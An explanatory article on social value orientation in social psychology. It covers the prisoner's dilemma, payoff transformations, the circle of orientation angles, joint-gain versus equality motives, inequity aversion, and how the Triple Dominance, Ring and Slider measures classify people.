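# Social value orientation: classifying people and artificial agents by how they weigh their own and others' payoffs

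## What does a social value orientation describe?

Social value orientation (SVO) is a concept from social psychology that describes how an actor prefers to divide outcomes between itself and others. It covers how much weight the actor puts on its own outcomes and on theirs, and whether it wants them to do well or badly. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s, when people playing simple games in laboratories repeatedly did not behave as selfish players would. Other fields study much the same thing under other names. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) lists social preferences, social motives, other-regarding preferences and welfare tradeoff ratios. More recently, researchers have begun to build orientations into artificial agents and to look for them in language models.

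### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is what a player receives from an outcome, not counting the player's concern for others. It can be money, points or a practical benefit such as a clean kitchen.

Two players, Ann and Ben, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. In the table, Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

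| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose Ann cares only about her own payoff. If Ben cooperates, she gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting earns her one more either way, so she doesn't need to guess what Ben will do. Ben is in the same position, so they both defect and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

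This game, the prisoner's dilemma, is the simplest case of a social dilemma. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines a social dilemma as a situation in which each person gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. One of its examples is heating during a fuel shortage. A household that turns down its thermostat is cold and saves almost none of the total supply, but if every household keeps the heat up, the fuel may run out and all of them freeze. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that defection hurt the others more than it benefits the defector. The game above meets this definition too, because when Ann defects she gains 1 and Ben loses 2, whatever Ben does.

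A substantial number of people cooperated in prisoner's dilemma experiments between strangers who chose once, anonymously, for fairly large sums, with no contact before or after, according to a review by Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Interest and Beyond*. These conditions leave little room for the usual selfish reasons to cooperate, such as guarding a reputation or hoping for a favour in return.

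### Given and effective matrix

The theory's founding idea is that people adjust payoffs for what happens to the other person, then act on the adjusted payoffs rather than the raw ones. Dawes illustrates this by noting that few of us would take $500 and leave a friend with nothing when we could have $498 each. People who choose the $498 give up two dollars but don't feel the loss, because they also value the friend's money.

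Harold Kelley and John Thibaut gave this idea its standard vocabulary in their 1978 book on interdependence theory, an account of how people's outcomes depend on one another. The table of raw payoffs is the given matrix. An actor converts it through an outcome transformation into the effective matrix, the table of values it acts on. Van Lange and colleagues illustrate the two matrices with a trip to the cinema. One person prefers film X and the other film Y, and these preferences make up the given matrix. But they want to go together, so each begins to consider the other's preference. The resulting values make up the effective matrix and may lead them to choose a different film.

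In the simplest transformation, Ann and Ben each add the other's payoff to their own and treat the sum as the value of the outcome.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |

Now Ann does better by cooperating whatever Ben does, with 6 against 5 if he cooperates and 5 against 4 if he defects. Cooperating lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises Ben's by 2, so she comes out 1 ahead once she counts his gains like her own. MacCoun and Polcz (2017), in *Social Propensities*, run the same transformation on a prisoner's dilemma with larger payoffs and get the same reversal. They argue that people who depart from the selfish prediction are in effect playing a different game from the one on the page. Dawes had made much the same point, that a payoff table can describe a social dilemma even when the people in it don't face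 one.

This second table applies only if both players transform their payoffs. If Ann adds the two payoffs and Ben does not, she cooperates and receives 1, while he defects and receives 4. She values that outcome at 5 and mutual defection at 4, so she chose well by her own values. But her transformation applies only to her, so it does not protect her from a player with a different one.

Kelley and Thibaut wrote as if people first judge a situation selfishly and then revise that judgment. Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, tried to apply the model to couples' household chores and leisure and concluded that the two tables are better understood as a tool for thinking than as a description of how people actually think. In a laboratory, the experimenter supplies the given matrix, so there is a first table to transform. Nobody supplies one at home,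 where partners rarely know each other's payoffs precisely, and a person who has come to enjoy a chore because of whom they do it with may no longer have a purely selfish rating of it to start from.

Borden's objection seems right as far as it goes, but it does little to undermine SVO. Van Lange and colleagues allow that a transformation may be pure habit, with virtually no processing. SVO requires only that the values people act on differ from their payoffs in some regular way.

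### Separating motive from strategy

A more serious difficulty is circularity. Dawes points out that if a person chooses one action over another, the chosen action by definition had the greater utility for that person. So if Ann cooperates, someone can always write down an effective matrix in which cooperating was best. That matrix explains her choice only if we can learn her transformation in some way other than watching her play this same game.

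We can't learn much from her choice alone either. If she defects, she may want the highest payoff for herself. She may instead want to beat Ben, and so care about the difference between their payoffs, which is 3 in her favour if only she defects, 3 in his favour if only he defects, and 0 otherwise. Defecting is then also better for her whatever Ben does. Or she may want their payoffs to be equal, in which case she defects only because she expects Ben to.

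Psychologists ran into this problem once experiments on two-person games, most of them prisoner's dilemmas, multiplied in the 1960s. The way out was the decomposed game, which Dean Pruitt and the pair David Messick and Charles McClintock proposed independently. Pruitt's version kept both players but changed how they saw the payoffs. Instead of a table of joint results, each player saw what its own choice would give to itself and to the other. Ann and Ben's game comes apart neatly in this way:

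- cooperating gives 1 to oneself and 2 to the other;
- defecting gives 2 to oneself and 0 to the other.

Adding up what each player receives from both players' choices reproduces the original table. If both cooperate, for instance, each gets 1 from its own choice and 2 from the other's, for a total of 3. The same table can also be split so that cooperating gives 0 to oneself and 3 to the other, while defecting gives 1 to each. The totals are the same, but cooperation now looks like a pure gift because the cooperator gets nothing from its own choice.

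People can behave differently when the same payoffs are presented in different forms. *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* reports that Pruitt found more cooperation in two of his decomposed versions than in the ordinary table, and less in another. Keiffer and Deutsch then ran three decomposed versions of their own against programmed opponents, and cooperation in all three differed from that in the basic game. The differences depended heavily on the opponent's strategy, and the details are uncertain because only six people played each combination of game and strategy. Still, the results are a problem for predicting choices from the given matrix alone.

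In a 1968 paper, Messick and McClintock used decomposition to measure the motives behind people's choices in experimental games. In the form that became standard, a person chooses among fixed splits between themselves and another person, whose moves don't affect the split. The chooser has no moves to anticipate, so strategy can't be confused with motive. The paper's model was probabilistic. It estimated how likely each of several goals was to govern a choice, rather than assigning each person one fixed goal. According to Kopelman and colleagues, who include Messick, three goals had sizable probabilities: maximizing one's own payoff, maximizing one's payoff relative to the other person's, and maximizing the joint payoff.

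Thibaut and Kelley's 1959 book largely assumed rational self-interest. Van Lange and colleagues credit the work of Messick, McClintock and their collaborators with inspiring the move from that model to the 1978 theory, which includes transformations.

### The usual types

A single decomposed game is enough to show the types that most studies use. This one comes from Van Lange, Otten and colleagues (1997), in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations*. The chooser picks one of three splits, in points:

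| Option | Self | Other | Sum | Self minus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 80 | 560 | 400 |
| B | 540 | 280 | 820 | 260 |
| C | 480 | 480 | 960 | 0 |

B is the individualistic choice because it gives the chooser the most. An individualist ignores the other person's 280. A is the competitive choice because it creates the widest gap. A competitor who picks A over B gives up 60 points to keep 200 from the other person. C is the cooperative or prosocial choice because it has the largest sum. It also splits the points equally, so it cannot show whether the chooser wanted joint gain or equality. The 1997 paper's definition of prosocial covers both.

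A common classification, which Kopelman and colleagues take from McClintock, adds altruism, the motive to maximise the other's gain. It groups individualism and competition as proself, and cooperation and altruism as prosocial. Pure altruists are very rare in these tasks with strangers, so most studies use only three types.

The group name "proself" covers both people who ignore others' payoffs and people who will give up some of their own payoff to stay ahead of others. "Prosocial" has so many everyday meanings that MacCoun and Polcz would rather drop it. They prefer the older names for the rules themselves: MaxOwn, MaxJoint, MaxRel (for relative advantage) and MaxOther. These are uglier but harder to misread, because each is named after what the actor is trying to maximize.

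Murphy and colleagues treat narrow self-interest as one particular orientation, the perfectly individualistic one, rather than as a neutral starting point to which some people add an orientation. The individualist's transformation leaves the payoffs unchanged. Murphy and colleagues add that this view is compatible with rational choice theory. A competitor or a cooperator can pursue their goal as consistently as an egoist, and allowing for different orientations only means dropping the assumption that everyone has the same goal.

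### Orientation, act and situation

An orientation is a preference over outcomes, but it is easily confused with the behaviour it produces, especially since "cooperative" can describe either an orientation or a move in the game. Someone with a cooperative orientation can have reason to defect. If a lone defector in Ann and Ben's game got 10 instead of 4, the game would still be a social dilemma by Dawes's definition. But if Ann wanted the largest sum and expected Ben to cooperate, the same orientation would now lead her to defect, because her 10 and Ben's 1 make 11, while mutual cooperation makes only 6.

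They also differ in experiments. If Ann learns, under the original payoffs, that Ben has already defected, she can defect too, leaving them with 2 each, or cooperate, leaving herself with 1 and him with 4. Someone who only wants the largest total should cooperate, since 5 is more than 4. But Van Lange and colleagues report in their 2007 chapter that at most 5% of people in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma cooperate after seeing that the other has defected. If prosocial people are as common as the tests suggest, most of them cannot be trying only to maximize the total. A wish for equality, which is also part of the usual definition, would explain why they defect.

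Even that figure changes with the circumstances. The same chapter describes an experiment by Batson and Ahmad in which participants learned that the other player had defected before they chose their own move. Some had first read that her romantic partner had just left her. Of those asked to imagine how she felt, 45% cooperated. Very few cooperated among those told to stay objective or those who were given no story. The given payoffs were the same, and participants already knew the other player's move, so empathy most likely changed the weight they put on her payoff.

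This raises the question of how far an orientation is a trait of the person. The 1997 paper defines SVO as a stable preference. The 2007 chapter treats the broader family of interpersonal orientations as shaped by the person, the partner and the situation, and MacCoun and Polcz say they are more interested in passing states than in traits.

Situations also differ in how much they reveal a person's orientation. Van Lange and colleagues give the example of a couple, John and Mary, planning a holiday. If John wants a beach and Mary wants Paris, each can be generous or selfish. But when both want Paris, generous and selfish people would make the same choice.

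## How do weights on own and others' payoffs define the orientations?

Each of the usual types is a particular mix of two weights, one on a person's own payoff and one on the other person's. *Toward a Model of Interpersonal Motivation in Experimental Games* (Griesinger and Livingston, 1973) expresses this idea geometrically. Its model describes a person's choices in decomposed games with a single number, the relative weight of the two payoffs. The motives that earlier researchers had defined separately are particular values of that number.

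### Eight directions on a circle

Put own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's payoff on the vertical axis. Each possible split is then a point in the plane. An orientation is a direction, measured as an angle counterclockwise from the horizontal axis. For a person whose angle is θ, an outcome has this value:

utility = cos(θ) × own payoff + sin(θ) × other's payoff

The cosine is the weight on the person's own payoff and the sine is the weight on the other's. At 0° the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so only the person's own payoff counts. At 45° both are about 0.71, so the two payoffs count equally. Steps of 45° around the circle give eight orientations, which MacCoun and Polcz name as shown below. The last column applies the formula to Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma.

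| Angle | Name | Weight on own | Weight on other | Prefers | Ann and Ben's game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Individualistic | 1 | 0 | the most for oneself | defects |
| 45° | Prosocial | 0.71 | 0.71 | the largest sum | cooperates |
| 90° | Altruistic | 0 | 1 | the most for the other | cooperates |
| 135° | Martyr | −0.71 | 0.71 | the other as far ahead as possible | cooperates |
| 180° | Masochistic | −1 | 0 | the least for oneself | cooperates |
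| 225° | Sadomasochistic | −0.71 | −0.71 | the smallest sum | defects |
| 270° | Sadistic | 0 | −1 | the least for the other | defects |
| 315° | Competitive | 0.71 | −0.71 | oneself as far ahead as possible | defects |

The clinical-sounding names refer only to the weights. A martyr would rather get 1 and have the other person get 4 than have both get 3. People whose orientations are directly opposite on the circle rank outcomes in reverse order, so a sadomasochist most prefers the outcome a prosocial person likes least. Researchers often write angles below the horizontal axis as negative numbers, so the competitive direction is −45°.

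A person's angle can fall anywhere between the eight named ones, and choices need not change at those angles. The previous example offered three splits between the chooser and the other person: 480 and 80, 540 and 280, and 480 each. Compared with the second split, the third gives the chooser 60 less and the other person 200 more. Someone prefers the third if their weight on the other's payoff is more than 0.3 times their weight on their own, which corresponds to an angle above 16.7°. Below −16.7°, the chooser prefers the first split, giving up the same 60 to reduce the other person's payoff by 200. Between those two angles, the chooser prefers the second. Different splits would move these boundaries, so the label a person receives depends partly on which splits the researcher offers.

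MacCoun and Polcz calculate the angle from the payoffs by taking the arctangent of the other's payoff divided by one's own. The calculation also requires the signs of the two payoffs, because a gain of 50 each and a loss of 50 each both give a ratio of 1, though the first lies in the prosocial direction and the second in the sadomasochistic one.

The angle also doesn't measure how strongly a person feels. The squares of the two weights always add up to 1, so someone who cares intensely about both payoffs and someone who barely cares about either can have the same angle. MacCoun and Polcz handle part of this with a separate parameter for clarity, which describes how consistently a person follows their rule, from merely leaning towards it to following it almost without exception.

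### When does cooperation pay?

In Ann and Ben's game, cooperating costs Ann 1 and gives Ben 2. Let *w* be the weight she puts on his payoff when the weight on her own is 1. Cooperating changes the weighted sum of their payoffs by 2*w* − 1, so by her own values she should cooperate when *w* is greater than 1/2. Since *w* is the tangent of the SVO angle, the threshold is about 26.6°.

Suppose Ann gives Ben's payoff a weight *w* of 0.4 relative to her own. If Ben cooperates, she values cooperating at 4.2 and defecting at 4.4. If he defects, she values cooperating at 2.6 and defecting at 2.8. She therefore defects whatever he does. At *w* = 0.6, she values cooperating at 4.8 and defecting at 4.6 if he cooperates, and at 3.4 and 3.2 if he defects, so she cooperates whatever he does. In this game, Ann cooperates if she values Ben's payoff more than half as much as her own.

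A person at 20° would therefore defect here and still choose the equal split in the points example. These choices are consistent because giving up 60 in the points example gives the other person 200, while at the rate in Ann and Ben's game it would give only 120.

A player prefers to cooperate at every angle between 26.6° and 206.6°, exactly half the circle. That half includes the masochist, who cooperates to lose a point and gives no weight to what Ben gets.

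Ben's move doesn't affect the result of this calculation, so Ann should cooperate with a defector as readily as with a cooperator. But very few people cooperate with a known defector. Either prosocial people want something that a weighted sum leaves out, or the weight they put on another person's payoff falls when that person defects. Researchers have found evidence for both explanations.

### Joint gain, equality or both

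Theorists long assumed that prosocial people maximize joint gain. In 1999 Paul Van Lange proposed that they also care about equality, meaning a small difference between the two payoffs. *A New Look at the Theory of Social Value Orientations* (Eek and Gärling, 2008) argues that equality is their dominant motive and perhaps their only one. Each of these three models turns the payoffs in Ann and Ben's game into a different effective matrix. The table gives the values for Ann. The equality column is minus the difference between the two payoffs, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

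| Outcome | Payoffs (Ann, Ben) | Joint gain | Equality | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Only Ann cooperates | 1, 4 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Only Ann defects | 4, 1 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If Ann wants joint gain, she cooperates whatever Ben does. If she wants only equality, she copies him, but she has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because both give equal payoffs. If she wants both joint gain and equality, she still copies him, but she hopes that he cooperates. With these weights, each value in the last column is twice the smaller payoff, so Ann is in effect trying to raise the payoff of whoever does worse.

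When Ann has to choose without knowing Ben's move, her choice can also depend on what she expects him to do. If she wants both joint gain and equality, she cooperates when she thinks the chance that he will cooperate is above one third. If she wants only equality, that chance must be above one half. If she wants only joint gain, her expectations don't affect her choice.

Equal weights are just one case. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, give a more general formula, which in the notation used here is:

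utility = own payoff + *w* × other's payoff − *e* × the gap between them

Here *e* is the weight on inequality. In Ann and Ben's game, Ann cooperates with a cooperator when 2*w* + 3*e* is greater than 1, and with a defector when 2*w* − 3*e* is greater than 1. People who meet only the first condition cooperate only with cooperators. Someone who values the two payoffs equally (*w* = 1) does this if *e* is above one third. Someone with *w* = 0.4, who would always defect if inequality didn't matter to them, does it if *e* is above about 0.07. So a mild dislike of unequal outcomes can lead someone who would otherwise narrowly prefer to defect to return cooperation.

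Van Lange's model fits what several studies have found about how people respond to cooperation. Ackermann and colleagues list his 1999 paper among those suggesting that prosocial people are more likely than individualists or competitors to return another's prosocial choices. They also cite work by Boone, Declerck and Kiyonari in which cooperation tended to depend on trust for prosocial people and on outside incentives for individualists. But they object that most of this literature sorts people into only two or three types, which loses information, and that some of the studies used hypothetical choices.

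### Inequity aversion

Economists reached a similar idea by another route. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt published a formula for inequity aversion that treats being behind differently from being ahead:

utility = own payoff − *a* × how far one is behind − *b* × how far one is ahead

They assume that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, so *b* is no larger than *a*. They also assume that *b* is at least 0 and less than 1. They considered *b* = 1 implausible because a person would then be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead by a dollar.

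For Ann, mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating alone is worth 1 − 3*a*, and defecting alone is worth 4 − 3*b*. If Ben defects, she should defect as well, however large *a* is. If he cooperates, she should cooperate when *b* is greater than one third. Under this formula, Ann can therefore be a conditional cooperator without wanting to increase the total payoff.

The formula can also be translated into angles. When Ann is ahead, it puts a weight of 1 − *b* on her own payoff and *b* on Ben's. If *b* is 1/3, his payoff counts half as much as hers, which puts her at the 26.6° threshold. When she is behind, the weights are 1 + *a* on her own payoff and −*a* on his, which points to the competitive side of the circle. If *a* is 1, her angle is −26.6°. An inequity-averse person therefore has two orientations and switches between them when their payoffs are equal.

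Some participants in Batson and Ahmad's empathy experiment cooperated with someone they knew had defected, but an inequity-averse Ann can never do this. A model with a separate weight on the other's payoff can allow it. If *e* is 0.2, for example, Ann cooperates with a known defector once *w* rises above 0.8. Empathy could plausibly raise *w* that far for some people.

### Do prosocial people want joint gain or equality?

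Eek and Gärling open their case with a story about two colleagues checking into a hotel. The hotel had one of its best rooms left, one slightly worse room and several much worse ones, all at the same price. Neither colleague wanted to take the best room and leave the other with a worse one, so each took a much worse room. Someone maximizing joint gain would not do this, because both colleagues would have been better off taking the two better rooms.

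Their experiments put the same kind of conflict into points. To pull joint gain and equality apart, they added a fourth option to the usual three:

| Option | Self | Other | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualistic | 560 | 300 | 860 |
| Competitive | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Joint gain | 500 | 800 | 1,300 |

Participants ranked the options in 12 such items, and 48 participants did so consistently enough to be classified. Of these, 40% ranked the equal option first, 43% the individualistic option and 17% the competitive option. Nobody consistently ranked joint gain first, which is hard to reconcile with the linear model. The joint-gain option gives the chooser the same payoff as the equal split and the other person 300 more, so anyone with a positive weight on the other's payoff should prefer it. Yet more than half of the people who ranked equality first ranked joint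 gain last.

They may simply have disliked getting less than the other person. To check, Eek and Gärling gave 23 prosocial people and 23 individualists a choice between 600 each, 500 each, and an unequal split of 700 and 600. In half of the items, the chooser would get the 700. Even then, prosocial people preferred 600 each, giving it an average rank of 2.72 on a scale where 3 is the most attractive, against 1.57 for the unequal split. They were turning down an extra 100 points that would not have reduced the other person's payoff. This preference would require *b* to be greater than 1, which Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not allow.

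The same study gives weaker evidence for a more surprising claim, that prosocial people prefer 500 each to an unequal split that gives each person at least 600. When the unequal split favored the chooser, 500 each had an average rank of 1.71, only slightly above the unequal split's 1.57. The ranks for the unequal split had a standard deviation of 0.87, which is large on a scale from 1 to 3, so prosocial people evidently disagreed about it, and some must have ranked it high.

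Another of their experiments asked whether prosocial people want smaller differences or only exact equality. Students could keep a fixed split, such as 400 for themselves and 200 for the other person, or take 300 and fill in the other's payoff within a given range. The 69 prosocial students behaved as follows:

- When the range was 100 to 500, so that 300 each was possible, they chose the equal split 47% of the time and kept the fixed split 27% of the time.
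- When the range stopped at 200, they kept the fixed split 76% of the time.
- When the range started at 400, they kept the fixed split 67% of the time.

Eek and Gärling conclude that prosocial people will sacrifice for equality but not for a smaller gap, but the equal option also reduced the gap more for the same sacrifice. Giving up 100 points to reach 300 each removes a gap of 200, while giving up 100 to reach 300 and 200, or 300 and 400, shrinks the gap by only 100. Someone with a *b* between one half and 1 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula would therefore make the same choices as most prosocial students, without any special attachment to exact equality.

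An older result they cite is a better test. In a 1982 study by Cunha, prosocial people preferred 9 for themselves and 5 for the other person to 8 and 6. Giving up a point would have given the other person a point and shrunk the gap by two, the same trade-off as moving from 400 and 200 to 300 each, but 8 and 6 is still unequal. Together with the prosocial people who turned down a harmless extra 100, this suggests that exact equality matters in itself, which a formula with a constant weight on the gap will miss.

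Prosocial people may still care about the total payoff. Eek and Gärling also gave the four-option questionnaire to 100 students and told half of them that each item had 1,500 points to distribute and that any leftover points would be destroyed.

| Classified as | Standard instructions | Told that leftover points are destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial, equal option | 22 | 9 |
| Prosocial, joint-gain option | 11 | 17 |
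| Individualistic | 12 | 11 |
| Competitive | 0 | 2 |
| Unclassified | 5 | 10 |

Adding one fact about waste made joint gain the more common choice among prosocial people, while the number of individualists barely changed. Even in Eek and Gärling's control group, which received the standard instructions, a third of the prosocial students chose joint gain. This contradicts the conclusion they had drawn from their ranking studies, that prosocial people do not find joint gain even potentially desirable.

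The wish for equality may not be unique to prosocial people. *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism?* (2006) found, contrary to its authors' expectations, that individualists also care about equality and will pass up gains when the outcomes are unequal. If so, caring about equality can't distinguish the prosocial type, though prosocial people may still give it more weight.

A reanalysis by MacCoun and Polcz suggests that joint gain is a more common motive than equality. They matched each of 56 people to the rule that best fitted their choices on a test by Murphy and colleagues, who had put real money at stake through a lottery. Joint gain fitted 61% best and equality 5%. However, their method may favour joint gain when the choices fit both motives. It assigned 63% to joint gain and none to equality on the three-option questionnaire, even though, as MacCoun and Polcz note, that questionnaire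 cannot distinguish the two motives.

The SVO angle can't reliably distinguish inequality aversion from maximizing joint gain. On the main part of Murphy and colleagues' test, a perfectly consistent inequality-averse person scores 37.48°, while a perfectly consistent maximizer of joint gain can score anywhere from 37.09° to 52.91°. The test's additional items are more useful here because they are designed to separate the two.

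Van Lange's combined model seems the safest interpretation of this evidence. Prosocial people often give up points for equality, and many also respond to the total payoff, especially when reminded that resources are going to waste. The weight given to each motive appears to depend on both the person and the instructions.

### When the weights depend on the other person

People may stop cooperating with defectors either because they want equal payoffs or because they put less weight on a defector's payoff. The second explanation fits Ackermann and colleagues' definition of reciprocity as the change in a person's orientation when they learn something about the other person.

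First, 148 people each chose one split between themselves and a stranger. The options were 85 and 15 (competitive), 100 and 50 (individualistic), 85 each (prosocial), and 50 and 100 (altruistic). Another 148 people then had their SVO angles measured, first towards an unknown person and then towards people who had made each of the four choices. The first group hadn't known that anyone would see their choices, so the second group had no reason to suspect them of trying to make an impression. The second group also couldn't gain anything later by being kind or harsh.

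| The other person | Mean SVO angle | Average amount given up to raise the other's payoff by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 21.1° | 0.42 |
| Chose the competitive split | 12.4° | 0.25 |
| Chose the individualistic split | 17.7° | 0.35 |
| Chose the prosocial split | 28.7° | 0.58 |

The altruistic choice produced almost the same angle as the prosocial one, 28.5°. Only about a tenth of the participants never changed their angle. Those who became harsher towards a competitor were mostly prosocial, while those who became kinder towards a prosocial person were mostly individualists and competitors.

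These averages fall on both sides of the threshold in Ann and Ben's game. If Ann weighed Ben's payoff at the average values, she would defect if he were a stranger (0.42) but cooperate if she knew him to be prosocial (0.58), even if she had no dislike of inequality. Individual weights varied widely, though, and few participants may have been close to the averages.

Still, changing weights probably can't account for everything. Someone who starts at 45° has to drop more than 18° before defecting becomes the better choice, but the mean drop towards a competitor was 9.4°. A defection in a prisoner's dilemma is also weaker evidence of bad intent than the choice of 85 and 15, since Ben may have defected only because he expected Ann to. A small drop is enough for people just above 26.6°, but a concern for equality seems the better explanation for those who value both payoffs equally.

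### What the plane leaves out

A point in the plane shows what two people receive, but not how it came about. A payoff of 1 for Ann and 4 for Ben is the same point whether Ben defected to exploit her, pressed the wrong button or had a computer choose for him, though she may feel very differently about the three cases. Fehr and Charness (2024) note that in some theories of social preferences people compare payoffs, while in others they respond to how kind the other player's strategy seems. In the second kind of theory, Ann can't value an outcome until she has a view about why Ben acted as he did.

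People's orientations can depend on who the other person is, even before that person does anything. Ackermann and colleagues describe a 1966 study by Sawyer in which people's orientations changed greatly depending on whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger or an antagonist. They also describe experiments by Schubert and Lambsdorff with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Palestinian participants rejected offers from Israelis significantly more often than offers from other Palestinians.

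The plane also leaves out what people have contributed and what they need. MacCoun and Polcz add rules for both. Their equity rule compares each person's payoff with that person's contribution. If Ann did twice as much of the work as Ben, a split of 4 for Ann and 2 for Ben is perfectly equitable, although it is unequal. Their rules for need take account of each person's current position. For example, a person might ordinarily look after themselves but give priority to the other once the other has fallen below some level. To apply these rules, a researcher has to know people's contributions or current positions as well as the payoffs on offer.

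In larger groups, "the other's payoff" can mean the others' total payoff or their average. Suppose cooperating costs Ann 1 and gives four other people 0.5 each. If she weighs their total gain of 2, her threshold for cooperating is still a weight of 1/2, or 26.6°. If she weighs their average gain of 0.5, the threshold rises to 2, or 63.4°, and a person who values others as much as herself will defect. The two-person formula provides no basis for choosing between the total and the average.

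Ann may also care about some members of the group more than others. In a three-player game, she can be generous to Ben and hostile to Carla in the same move, so no single SVO angle describes her. She needs a separate weight for each person's payoff, which makes her orientation a direction on a sphere rather than a circle. De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, develops a similar geometry that represents each player's altruistic, selfish, antagonistic or neutral stance as a vector, and applies it to three-player games.

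## How is a person's orientation measured, and how common is each?

Because few people could state the weight they put on a stranger's payoff, researchers infer a person's orientation from their choices in a series of decomposed games. The three widely used tests are the Triple Dominance Measure, the Ring Measure and the Slider Measure. They often put the same person in different categories, and the two most popular ones give very different counts of competitors.

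### Triple Dominance Measure

One of this test's nine items is the game from the first section, with splits of 480 and 480, 540 and 280, and 480 and 80. The other eight follow the same pattern with slightly different numbers, and the order of the options varies. For their 1997 paper, Van Lange and colleagues told people that the other person was a stranger they would never knowingly meet, and asked them to imagine that the points were valuable to both of them. Anyone who makes at least six of the nine choices in line with one orientation gets that label, and everyone else stays unclassified.

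*Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) prints all nine items. Three appear below, with the chooser's payoff first. The last column uses the weighted-sum formula from the previous section. It gives the weight on the other's payoff, relative to the chooser's own, above which the prosocial option scores higher than the individualistic one.

| Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive | Weight needed |
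|---|---|---|---|
| 480, 480 | 540, 280 | 480, 80 | 0.30 |
| 490, 490 | 560, 300 | 500, 100 | 0.37 |
| 510, 510 | 560, 300 | 510, 110 | 0.24 |

On the nine items, the boundary between the prosocial and individualistic labels is a weight of 0.3 on the other person's payoff, or an angle of 16.7°. Someone just above that weight makes seven prosocial choices, and someone just below it makes six individualistic ones.

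The six-of-nine rule screens out most careless answers, because a person who picks at random has about a 13% chance of making six matching choices. But the rule also excludes some people who answered carefully. As Liu and colleagues point out, five prosocial and four individualistic choices may reflect a mixed orientation. In one of the 1997 studies, 115 of 573 people remained unclassified.

### Ring Measure

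The Ring Measure, which Liebrand published in 1984, covers the whole circle of orientations. In its usual form, it has 24 points spaced 15° apart on a circle, and people make 24 choices, each between two neighbouring points. On a circle with a radius of 100, one choice is between 100 for oneself with 0 for the other person and 97 for oneself with 26 for the other. An individualist takes the 100. On the far side of the circle, where the chooser's payoffs are losses, an individualist would rather lose 97 while the other person gains 26 than lose 100 while the other person gets nothing.

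The researcher then adds up the payoffs the person chose for themselves and, separately, those they chose for the other. Most of these payoffs cancel out, because nearly every chosen point has a counterpart on the opposite side. For a perfectly consistent individualist, the totals are 200 for self and 0 for the other, which gives an angle of 0°. A competitor's angle is −45° and a sadist's is −90°. Larger totals indicate more consistent choices, since haphazard choices cancel out almost completely.

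### Slider Measure

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf introduced the Slider Measure in 2011 to get a finer score from fewer questions. Each of its six main items is a line with a split of payoffs at each end, and people choose the point they like best. In the paper version, they mark the line and write down the two payoffs at that point, which shows the researcher whether they understood the task. The six lines connect four splits that represent the altruistic, prosocial, individualistic and competitive orientations.

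The table shows how a pure individualist answers, with the chooser's payoff first.

| Item | One end | Other end | Individualist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | any point |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 85, 15 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 100, 50 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 100, 50 |

To score these answers, the researcher averages the six payoffs for self and the six for the other person, subtracts 50 from both averages, and converts their ratio into an angle:

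SVO angle = arctan [(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)]

The subtraction is needed because the circle on which the four splits lie is centred at 50 and 50. The individualist's own payoffs add up to 555, an average of 92.5. The other person's average depends on item 1, where the individualist gets 85 whatever they choose. If they choose 85 for the other, the other's payoffs add up to 335, an average of about 55.8, and the angle is the arctangent of 5.8/42.5, or 7.8°. If they choose 15, the other's average is about 44.2 and the angle is −7.8°. A perfect individualist can therefore score anywhere between these two angles.

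Murphy and colleagues calculated the scores of the other ideal types the same way and set the category boundaries halfway between neighbouring types.

| Orientation | Score for perfectly consistent answers | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 61.39° | above 57.15° |
| Prosocial | 37.09° to 52.91° | 22.45° to 57.15° |
| Individualistic | −7.82° to 7.82° | −12.04° to 22.45° |
| Competitive | −16.26° | below −12.04° |

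The prosocial range is for someone who maximizes joint gain, but it also contains the score of someone who only wants equality.

These scores differ from the angles in the weighted-sum formula, where a competitor is at −45° and an altruist at 90°. The sliders cover only the upper right of the circle, so the scores are closer together. Because each slider is a straight line, a person who follows the formula always prefers one end to any point in between, unless every point is equally good. Anyone who follows it and weighs the other's payoff at more than 0 but less than about 0.41 of their own therefore scores 7.82°. Between about 0.43 and 1, the score is always 37.09°. Scores between those two come mostly from people who stop partway along a slider, perhaps because they want to narrow the gap between the payoffs or settle on a compromise. A score of 20° is evidence of moderate concern for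 others, but it doesn't give an exact weight.

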